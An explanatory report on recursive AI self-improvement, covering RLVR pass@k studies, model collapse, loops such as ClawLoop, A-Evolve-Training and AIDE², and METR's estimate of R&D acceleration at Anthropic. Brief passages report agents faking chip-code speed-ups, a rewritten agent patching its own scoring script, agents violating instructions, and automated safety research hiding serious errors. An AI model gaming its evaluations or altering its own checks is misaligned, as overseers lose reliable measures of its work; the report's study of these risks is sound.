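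Yang (2026), a statistician at Texas A&M University, questions in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* whether the curves cross as often as people thought. Yang retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, under the usual limits on answer length. Only one narrowly met a proper statistical standard for a crossing, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. The length limit alone could change the result. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a short limit cuts off more of their answers and makes the trained model look better.

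With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base models at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with seven billion weights showed no reliable loss. One of the small models, ProRL, came from researchers who had argued that longer training would solve this problem.

Yang also found that training can have very different effects on equally difficult problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Results on hard problems improved on average. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer.

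The most recent result is mixed. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with one billion weights through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that training did not change how the model reasons, partly because its internal signals for detecting mistakes barely improved. But the base model could already solve nearly every problem in this test, which left little room for new abilities to show.

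Yue and colleagues' strongest claim, that this kind of training cannot take a model beyond what its base model can do, now looks overstated. Their observation that training can remove some abilities while making others more reliable has held up, at least for small models. None of these experiments used a leading company's largest models, so they do not show whether much longer and more varied training has the same effect.

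Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task about 11% of the time, if errors are independent. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. The agent may have learned nothing new about any single step, but it can now complete tasks it usually failed before. This lets a self-improvement loop use longer tasks. But the next round of training also depends on rare successes, and this round may have removed some of them.

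### Model collapse

Losing rare answers is also the central problem in an older debate about what researchers call model collapse. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate.

Suppose one bug repair in 100 uses an unusual method, and each new model trains only on 100 repairs written by the previous one. The chance that none of those 100 uses the method is 37%. If none does, the next model has no examples of it to train on and will probably not use it in the repairs it writes. Over many rounds, other rare methods disappear in the same way, leaving mostly the common ones.

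The usual reply is that this happens because each round replaces the original data. If developers add the new repairs to the original ones instead, every later model still sees the unusual method. *Compositional Self-Improvement* similarly mixes examples from the original training levels into each round. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems can bring in outside information. Nobody has established how much outside information a loop needs to avoid degrading.

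A loop that filters its data with a test suite differs from the one in the 2024 result because the tests add information that the model did not supply, which keeps wrong repairs from accumulating. But a filter can only select from the attempts it receives, so if the model has stopped using the unusual method, no test can bring it back. Filtering therefore protects much better against accumulating errors than against a narrowing range of methods.

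Training can be unstable even when the rewards are correct. Chen, Wang and Qu describe experiments by Lin in which a programming model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. This happened even though the reward came from a genuine check and standard limits restricted how much training could change the model. They also cite a study of self-play which found that collapse is the normal outcome when a loop does not control either which data enter training or how the reward connects to an outside check.

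### When to accept a new model

A round of training can make a model worse, so a loop needs a way to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. ClawLoop has no such step, so each round's model becomes the starting point for the next regardless of its score. A sound decision requires at least a held-out test, a check for lost abilities and a fair comparison of compute.

The loop must not use the held-out test to make decisions. ClawLoop did not use its three benchmarks for training or task selection, so its scores on them are much better evidence than its scores on tasks it made itself. However, the researchers chose to report three rounds after seeing how benchmark scores changed with the number of rounds. This probably made little difference, but a loop that used a test this way every round would gradually fit itself to the test.

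A model's average score can rise even as it loses the ability to solve some problems. If its score on 1,000 problems rises from 70% to 72%, it may have gained 20 problems and lost none, or gained 80 and lost 60. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, along with the final score. Both models should attempt each problem many times, because a single failure may be bad luck.

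To detect a small loss in ability, adding more problems helps more than making more attempts at each. Yang calculated that 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each would detect one small but real loss 88% of the time, while the same number of attempts spread over 1,000 problems would detect it only 49% of the time. Such a test still covers only the abilities that somebody thought to include. For example, if a model trained to fix bugs became worse at explaining its repairs, a test of only bug fixing would not detect the change.

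A fair comparison requires equal computing in both training and use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* sets a good example in its reinforcement learning experiment by counting the text generated for labels, warm-up and practice. By that count, the model with the warm-up reached 55.6% on a set of Python tasks with half the budget the other model needed to reach 54.3%. Yang, Hao and colleagues report what ClawLoop cost but do not compare it with the cost of ClawGym.

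A new model can also score higher because it uses more computing on each answer. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computing when answering, in which the best method gained 7.1 points but used about 20 times as much computing. Tests should therefore give a successor and its predecessor the same limits on attempts and answer length, and those limits should not cut off one model's answers much more often than the other's. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave credit for a correct final answer anywhere in the response, the base model's scores rose on every test, so part of the apparent gain in reasoning comes from putting answers in the expected format.

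### How many rounds loops have run

Published loops that retrain a language model in distinct rounds have mostly been short:

| Loop | Rounds | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| BenchEvolver, programming problems | 1 | The improved model never wrote problems of its own |
| R-Zero, mathematics | 3 | Most of the gain came in round 1, and the self-made answers became less accurate |
| ClawLoop, work with files and tools | 3 | Two of the three benchmarks had levelled off |
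| *Compositional Self-Improvement*, programs and multi-step questions | 3 | Rare combinations and unreliable parts still caused errors |
| The same, additions and symbol runs | 8 | Runs that crossed a join by several symbols remained unsolved |
| The same, mazes | 12 | Weaker starting models had levelled off early |

In most of these cases, the immediate reason for stopping was that the planned rounds had ended. Yang, Hao and colleagues chose three rounds to balance performance against cost and left longer runs to future work, although SkillsBench scores were still rising with further rounds. The multi-step questions could not go beyond four steps because the collection that supplied them contains none longer.

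The longest runs, on mazes, additions and symbols, were also the most artificial. They used a model with 14 million weights, about 2,000 times smaller than ClawLoop's, and people planned in advance how the difficulty would rise each round. ClawLoop set its own difficulty and worked on realistic tasks, but ran for only a quarter as many rounds as the maze runs.

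## From improving a model to building its successor

Nearly all the loops described so far started from a model that people had already designed and pretrained, and improved it with further training. To build a new generation, a developer also has to choose the model's design, assemble the text it will learn from, and carry out a training run that is too expensive to repeat if it goes wrong. AI now does a good deal of this work, but it has a much smaller role in deciding what to train and how.

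### What a new generation needs

Practice tasks come late in the process. Before they are any use, the developer needs:

- **Data.** Someone has to collect and filter an enormous amount of text, and decide how much of it should be code, mathematics or ordinary prose.
- **A design.** This includes the architecture, which is the structure of the network, and the learning algorithm, which determines how each batch of data changes the weights.
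- **Infrastructure.** Large-scale pretraining runs on thousands of chips at once. The software has to divide the work among them and recover when some of them fail.
- **A plan for the computing power.** Computing spent on experiments is not available for the final run. Within that run, the developer can pay for a larger model or for more text.
- **Judgement about scale.** Developers try ideas on small models first, and some ideas that work there fail on large ones.

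Small experiments can favor a design that turns out worse at larger scale. Suppose design A has an avoidable error of 1.00 in small experiments and design B has 0.95, so B looks better. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies A's error by 0.90 and B's by 0.92. With 1,000 times as much computing, A's error is 0.90³, or about 0.729, and B's is 0.95 × 0.92³, or about 0.740. A is now the better design, and its lead keeps growing. A developer could predict this reversal by measuring both rates of improvement, but the rates are so close that ordinary variation between runs could hide the difference.

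Large runs also leave less room for trial and error. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, estimate very roughly that one training trial on a model with 30 billion weights takes 1,000 times as much compute as one on a model with 124 million, the scale of earlier public demonstrations of automated research. A system can repeat every experiment on the small model until chance differences average out, but each repeat on the large model requires another full training run at that scale.

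*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI worked at each stage of the project, on a scale from 1 to 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, at which AI plans, carries out and revises the work within goals that people set. Designing the architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2, at which AI follows a procedure that people have specified, and never rose above 3. Nothing reached level 5, at which AI also chooses the research objectives. The developers were rating their own work, but their ratings agree with the account of OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra.

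Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and hardware, and test the result exhaustively in the real world. A loop could probably run for some time without new hardware, since a better algorithm gets more out of the chips a company already owns, but it would need that testing from the first round.

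### Faster code for training

Gemini models have already helped to speed up Gemini's training. They propose the program changes in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that sped up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23%. This shortened Gemini's training by about 1%, according to an explainer by the blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*.

The overall gain was small because the routine took up little of the total time. If a routine accounts for a share *f* of training time and becomes *s* times as fast, the share of time saved is

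$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With *s* = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, *f* is about 5%. Even if the routine had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter. To save more, the system has to find another slow routine, and it can speed up each one only until that routine reaches the limits of the chip.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, argue that recursive improvement will have to come mostly from better learning algorithms, because hardware limits the gains from faster code and the finite supply of human text limits the gains from better data. A better learning algorithm gets more ability out of the same amount of computing in every later training run, including the one that produces the next AI researcher.

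### Training a 30-billion-weight model without people

A-Evolve-Training, built at Amazon, automates the work of a team that improves a pretrained model. It was tested in a public competition where entrants trained the same model, NVIDIA's Nemotron, to solve logic puzzles. People first built and checked working code, data and evaluation tools, then did not intervene until the final submission.

Each of the four rounds used eight identical agents. One reran the original recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as changes to the data mix or the learning schedule. They edited the code, started training runs, fixed errors and recorded results. Another agent summarised the results, and a "meta agent" then wrote the search plan for the next round. All eight agents started each round from the original code, with no memory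 of earlier rounds. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that passed unfinished work to one another, like a human team, but chance differences accumulated until the researchers could no longer tell which change had helped.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | The recipe that people wrote |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better basic training settings |
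| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Earlier gains combined, with more attention to chance variation |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Heavy training on the weakest subject |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Subjects rebalanced, and a new way to choose the final version |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000. In the third round, the agents raised the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The meta agent's next instructions were to find changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, and the fourth round produced some.

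Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery because the loop changed what it counted as evidence. But people had anticipated the problem: the meta agent's fixed instructions already told it to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to treat a gap between them as a signal. It was still useful that the agent applied that rule well. The loop also read the leaderboard after every round, so the final 0.86 doesn't come from a strictly held-out test.

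This was a single campaign on one model and one kind of puzzle. Shi and colleagues have since run the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but had no human result to compare it with. In every case NVIDIA had already done the pretraining. The system also never used the trained model as one of its agents, so the agents were no better at research in later rounds than in the first.

### An agent that rewrites a research agent

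AIDE², from the startup Weco AI, rewrites an AI research agent's harness rather than changing its model. The harness is the code around the model that decides what the model sees, which idea it tries next and how it checks results.

It has two loops, which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a program and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries to improve the program's score. The tasks include training a model, solving hard optimisation puzzles and improving the harness of another agent. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code. The grade of agent *a* is

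$$\frac{r^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_1) + r^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_2) + \dots + r^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_T)}{T}$$

where *x̂<sub>t</sub>* is the solution that the agent hands in for task *t*, *T* is the number of tasks and *r*<sup>priv</sup> is a score on hidden data. While it works, the research agent sees only a public score. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its hidden grade beats the best so far.

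The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The loop started from a simple agent, accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so about three fifths of the rise only brought the loop's agent level with the human-built one. Two more runs also found improvements, but accepted only two and four rewrites.

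The final version divides its attempts among five general strategies, such as cautious changes or complete rewrites, using a rule much like the one ProbeLLM uses to decide where to search for failures. Every fifth step, it applies a different strategy to the best solution so far to avoid getting stuck. It also shows the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole history. This made the prompts about seven times shorter on one outside benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, which leaves more of a fixed budget for new attempts.

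Choosing the best of 99 rewrites by their hidden grades will favour some lucky ones, so results on outside benchmarks are more informative. Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The final version matched or beat the human-built agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

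The agents also cheated less. On tasks that ask for faster chip code, the researchers checked whether a measured speed-up survived when they put the code into a real training program. The starting agent's speed-ups failed this check in 55% of cases, the final version's in 32% and the human-built agent's in 39%. There were only 38 cases, so the final version's lead over the human-built agent is only about three cases. The drop of about nine cases from the starting agent to the final version is more convincing.

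One accepted change affected the evaluation itself. A scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed, and the rewritten agent included a patch that fixed this. The patch was sensible, but it means that an agent under selection could alter how its own scoring ran, and a less benign patch might have been accepted the same way.

AIDE² comes closest of the systems here to improving an AI researcher, but it did not train a successor. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote changes to agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and both models stayed fixed throughout.

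### How seldom agents change the learning algorithm

Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to test the kind of work they consider most important. An agent gets the code of a research project and four hours on one powerful chip to improve the project's training algorithm. The agent can run a quick, approximate test any number of times. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the resulting model. The ten projects cover methods from reinforcement learning to pruning, which removes weights from a finished model.

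To compare the projects, Chi and colleagues put every result on one scale. An uninformative model scores 0, the project's original algorithm 0.1 and a perfect result 1. For results better than the original, the score is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\text{improvement over the original}}{\text{distance from the original to a perfect result}}$$

Six AI systems, most of them tested at several levels of reasoning effort, averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, meaning it closed about a sixth of the distance. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent made things worse or delivered no working model. These figures somewhat understate the agents' ability, because a perfect result is often impossible. On the pruning task, for example, a perfect result would require a model to predict every next word with certainty. The study also has no human baseline, and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

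What the agents changed is more revealing than their scores. A language model sorted the 263 submissions that contained a real change:

| What the submission changed | Submissions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only how the run goes, such as its length, its settings or which version to keep | 141 | 0.126 |
| How the model learns, such as the objective, the update rule or the training data | 122 | 0.226 |

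So more than half of the submissions didn't change the learning process, though the instructions asked for a better training algorithm. Those that changed it scored higher, but stronger systems were also more likely to try, so the table doesn't show how much the change itself helped. Agents tried 8% of the time at the lowest reasoning effort and 64% at the highest, while the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

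Some of the best submissions changed the problem. In one task, a model learns a puzzle by reinforcement learning. Several agents wrote a program that solves the puzzle and trained the model to copy its moves, and the model reached a perfect score. This approach is clever, but it works only where someone can write a solver, so it doesn't improve how later models learn from trial and error. Another agent, working on how to average 72 models, first built a tool that tested a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, as a human researcher might well have done.

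### Measurable problems and open questions

Agents do much better when the goal is to improve a known score. In August 2026 *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested agents on ten ways models misbehave, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each failure while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods reduced the targeted failures, and also worked on a held-out benchmark and in simulated conversations. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger too, which is a modest test of whether an idea still works at a larger scale.

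Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. The comparison favours the agents, since it uses their strongest method, while the researchers had only one attempt. But starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results, so the agents may not need much guidance for this kind of problem.

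Agents have been less successful when nobody can say in advance what a good answer would look like. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. The researchers who had written the papers reviewed the agents' versions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

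Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. But these reviewers knew the subject better than almost anyone, and they judged aspects of the work that a benchmark would have missed. Kirgis and colleagues also read the complete records of the agents' work and found that the agents sometimes violated their instructions.

Rejection is at least visible, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then train the next model believing they had made it safe. This danger is much smaller for the ten failures in the Anthropic study because benchmarks can measure them. It is greatest for judgements that have no benchmark, such as whether the evidence as a whole shows that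 a successor is safe.

### What the companies count

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the lines of code the company merges into its own software, but this figure doesn't measure who makes the decisions. The researcher Zitong Yang pointed out in Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that developers have to check the code line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work.

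The claim that Claude "leads" 26% of research and development comes from a newer index, for which Anthropic used its own models to rate how independently Claude works on each part of the work. By the same measure, Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic also states that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part it measured. Because Anthropic published only overall shares, a reader cannot tell whether the 26% consists of routine monitoring or includes decisions about the next model's design.

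OpenAI publishes success rates for each category of task, but not how independently its agents work, so its figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's, even though both companies sort tasks in the same way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends reporting the level of automation for each category and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task, which would show where the loop was about to close.

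In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour assignments had still needed human intervention. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduced from an OpenAI report shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. That is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure research output.

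OpenAI also scores its models on self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). The tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up chip code, running experiments and improving another model. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so the 57.9% can't be read as a pass rate or as a measure of how close the model is to self-improvement.

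### Is the improved system a better improver?

A system could do every kind of work described above without its progress accelerating. Progress would accelerate only if each version were better than the last at producing the next one. A September 2026 paper by researchers in China on "the last AI built by humans" puts this at the top of a five-level scale. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robotics paper that uses the scale, describes it as running from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process. At the lower levels people lead most of the work, while at the higher levels the AI identifies its own weaknesses and decides what to do about them. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that responsibility would shift to AI so gradually that there might never be an obvious last model built by people.

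Most systems could not reach the top level, however well they performed, because their method of improvement never changes. Clune, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed, handmade methods limit how fast such systems can improve. A-Evolve-Training could revise its search plan, but not the rules for revising it. In the main AIDE² run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, and the agents it improved never took over.

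The Darwin Gödel Machine let improved agents make the next changes, and raised its score on a set of software problems from 20% to 50%. When the agent making the changes was kept fixed, the score reached only 39%. This suggests that better agents made better changes. But the two runs soon had different agents to modify, so part of the gap may come from starting with better ones. In SEAL, a narrower example from MIT, a model writes its own training examples and settings, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the retrained version does well. After two rounds, accuracy on newly learned facts rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. The model became better at writing its own training material, but the procedure that taught it to do so stayed the same.

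A higher score on ordinary tasks is a poor substitute for testing this directly. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score does not reliably indicate its potential for further self-improvement. A loop that always keeps the highest-scoring agent may therefore discard the one whose descendants would have been best.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls the direct way to check whether a newer improver is better than an older one a swap test. Researchers give both improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare what each builds. Among 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed a better improver, but only four of those had compared an earlier and a later one under such conditions. Only 22% of the 90 had evaluated two or more repeats of the whole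 loop, so many of the other results could depend on one lucky run.

Weco ran a swap test, which it calls the ignition test, on AIDE². The agent from step 47 and the human-built agent each drove the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code. The improved agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The improved agent got near its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40. That would matter a great deal if it held up, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to tell. The test suggests that a machine-made agent can drive the loop about as well as one that took engineers two years to build, but it gives no sign yet of acceleration.

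A stronger experiment would do the same with whole models. Researchers would give an older model and its successor the same code, data, computing budget and time, and ask each to train a new model from scratch without human help. The two would have to choose a design using small runs only, and the researchers would then train each design with, say, 100 times as much computing, which would test judgement about scale. An independent team would evaluate the results on tests that neither model had seen. If *Q*(*M*) is the quality of what model *M* builds, the gain from one generation to the next is

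$$\Delta_1 = \mathbb{E}[Q(M_1)] - \mathbb{E}[Q(M_0)]$$

A positive Δ₁ would show that the successor is the better improver. To show acceleration, the researchers would have to repeat the test with a third generation and find that Δ₂ was larger than Δ₁. They would also need a control in which the older model makes more attempts for the same money.

The main obstacle is the number of runs. If results from the same model vary with a standard deviation *σ*, then detecting a true difference *d* four times out of five takes roughly

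$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs for each model, at the usual 5% level of significance. Suppose *σ* is 0.01 on a scale like Weco's. A difference of 0.01 would take about 16 runs for each model, and one of 0.002, the gap in the ignition test, about 400. No company could afford that many runs at the size of its largest models. It would have to use small ones, and then judge whether the answer holds at scale.

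## How much AI already speeds up AI development

Without such an experiment, estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development rely on records of ordinary work. These include counts of code, surveys of how productive researchers feel, and measurements of how quickly each new model improves on the last. The estimates differ widely, partly because a large gain in coding can produce only a small gain in the models.

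### From faster coding to better models

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code and 24 reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes her coding eight times as fast, the coding takes two hours and the whole week's work takes 26. She is only about 1.5 times as productive because the other 24 hours of work did not speed up. Work that did not speed up also limited the gain from the faster routine in Gemini's training.

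Her project also has to wait for experiments to run. If waiting takes half of the project's time, the whole project moves only 1.2 times as fast. Models also improve partly because companies train them with more computing power each year. If better methods supply half of the yearly improvement and computing power supplies the other half, methods that advance 1.2 times as fast make the models improve only about 1.1 times as fast, despite the eightfold gain in coding.

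This calculation assumes that she goes on working as before, but people do more of whatever has become easier. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity more than quality. Kwa (2026) thinks the figure still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if today's code is as good as the old code and no wordier. Some of his colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, disagree.

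Kwa's conclusion is less strange than it looks. If every idea needed a fixed amount of code, and coding had taken half of everyone's time, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because work on the ideas themselves would then have filled the whole week. Unless coding used to take at least seven eighths of the time, an eightfold rise means that people now use much more code per idea, presumably because it helps. A common economic formula for work of this kind is

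$$R = C^{\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *R* is research output, *C* the amount of code, *N* the amount of other work and *α* the share of time that goes on coding. If *C* rises eightfold and *N* stays the same, a researcher who codes 40% of the time becomes 8<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 2.3, times as productive, compared with 1.5 in the first calculation. But if AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real rise is only fourfold and the result drops to 1.7.

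More code also doesn't necessarily mean more good ideas. One reader replied to Kwa that AI lets people test product ideas faster and more cheaply, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

People's own estimates are lower than Kwa's formula might suggest. In a survey published in May, participants told METR (2026) that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and its speed by 3. METR expects the gain in speed to overstate the gain in value, since nobody would have bothered with some of the extra work otherwise. Participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5 times in March 2027. METR was cautious about even these figures, and its own staff gave lower ones than the other participants.

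### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence of capability growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

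The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
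| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's overall judgement concerns "well-specified tasks" and compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project share this judgement, but they disagreed among themselves. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly defined work.

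Unreleased models make a large difference to the result. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that three of them are better than any model the public has seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it.

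A single jump in progress can look like acceleration even if research has not become faster. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 added about six months of extra progress. A year with such a jump, but otherwise at the old pace, would show 18 months of progress and so appear to be 1.5 times as fast. That is the bottom of METR's interval, so a jump could account for much of the measured acceleration but probably not all of it.

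*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, redraws METR's chart in several ways and comes to a similar view. A jump at Mythos alone does not fit the newest models, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits well. On that reading, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's main figure. Only three unreleased models distinguish the two readings, and dprkay suspects that two of them are different stages of models already released.

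### How much of the acceleration AI explains

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models grows every year but that growth has not sped up. Forecasting AI Futures considered whether the Mythos jump happened because the model was unusually large, in which case later models would fall back toward the old trend. METR's finding also counts against that explanation. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez reports that these factors could not explain why it lasted.

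METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress runs at 2.0 times the old rate, the increase is 1.0, and removing 80% of it leaves a rate of 1.2. Progress is then 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The 1.7 calculated here is uncertain, since applying the same 80% share across METR's wider range of rates gives anything from 1.2 to 2.1.

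Even 1.7 would be remarkable. In the earlier example, half of all progress came from more computing power, whose growth has not sped up, so methods would have to advance three times as fast for overall progress to double. METR notes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

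It is also unclear what people mean when they name such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, at the same quality and in every activity, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that the gain was that large. People may instead be thinking of the tasks they now give to AI, where it helps most, or of tasks they would never have attempted without it.

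METR had already criticised Anthropic's staff surveys in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The October polls at least agree with the other evidence that AI is speeding up development. METR calls the surveys and interviews consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with a much smaller increase.

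Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through work it completes alone, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. This fits Anthropic's own index of automation, on which Claude leads only about a quarter of the work. The 80% is therefore not the share of research that AI does by itself. A speed-up of this size doesn't require a closed loop, because it can happen while people still choose the experiments and judge the results.

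### What readers have to take on trust

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important kinds of evidence affected. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

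The public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. Outsiders can examine the index scores and argue about where the trend line bends, as dprkay did, but they can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. thezvi notes that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, so more access would not settle everything.

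Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

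The cuts do not mean the estimate is too high. METR was fully free to reach its own conclusions, and according to thezvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But people who share an office and internal charts with a company for 11 weeks can come to share its assumptions, and the usual safeguard is to let others see the data.

### Anthropic's own threshold

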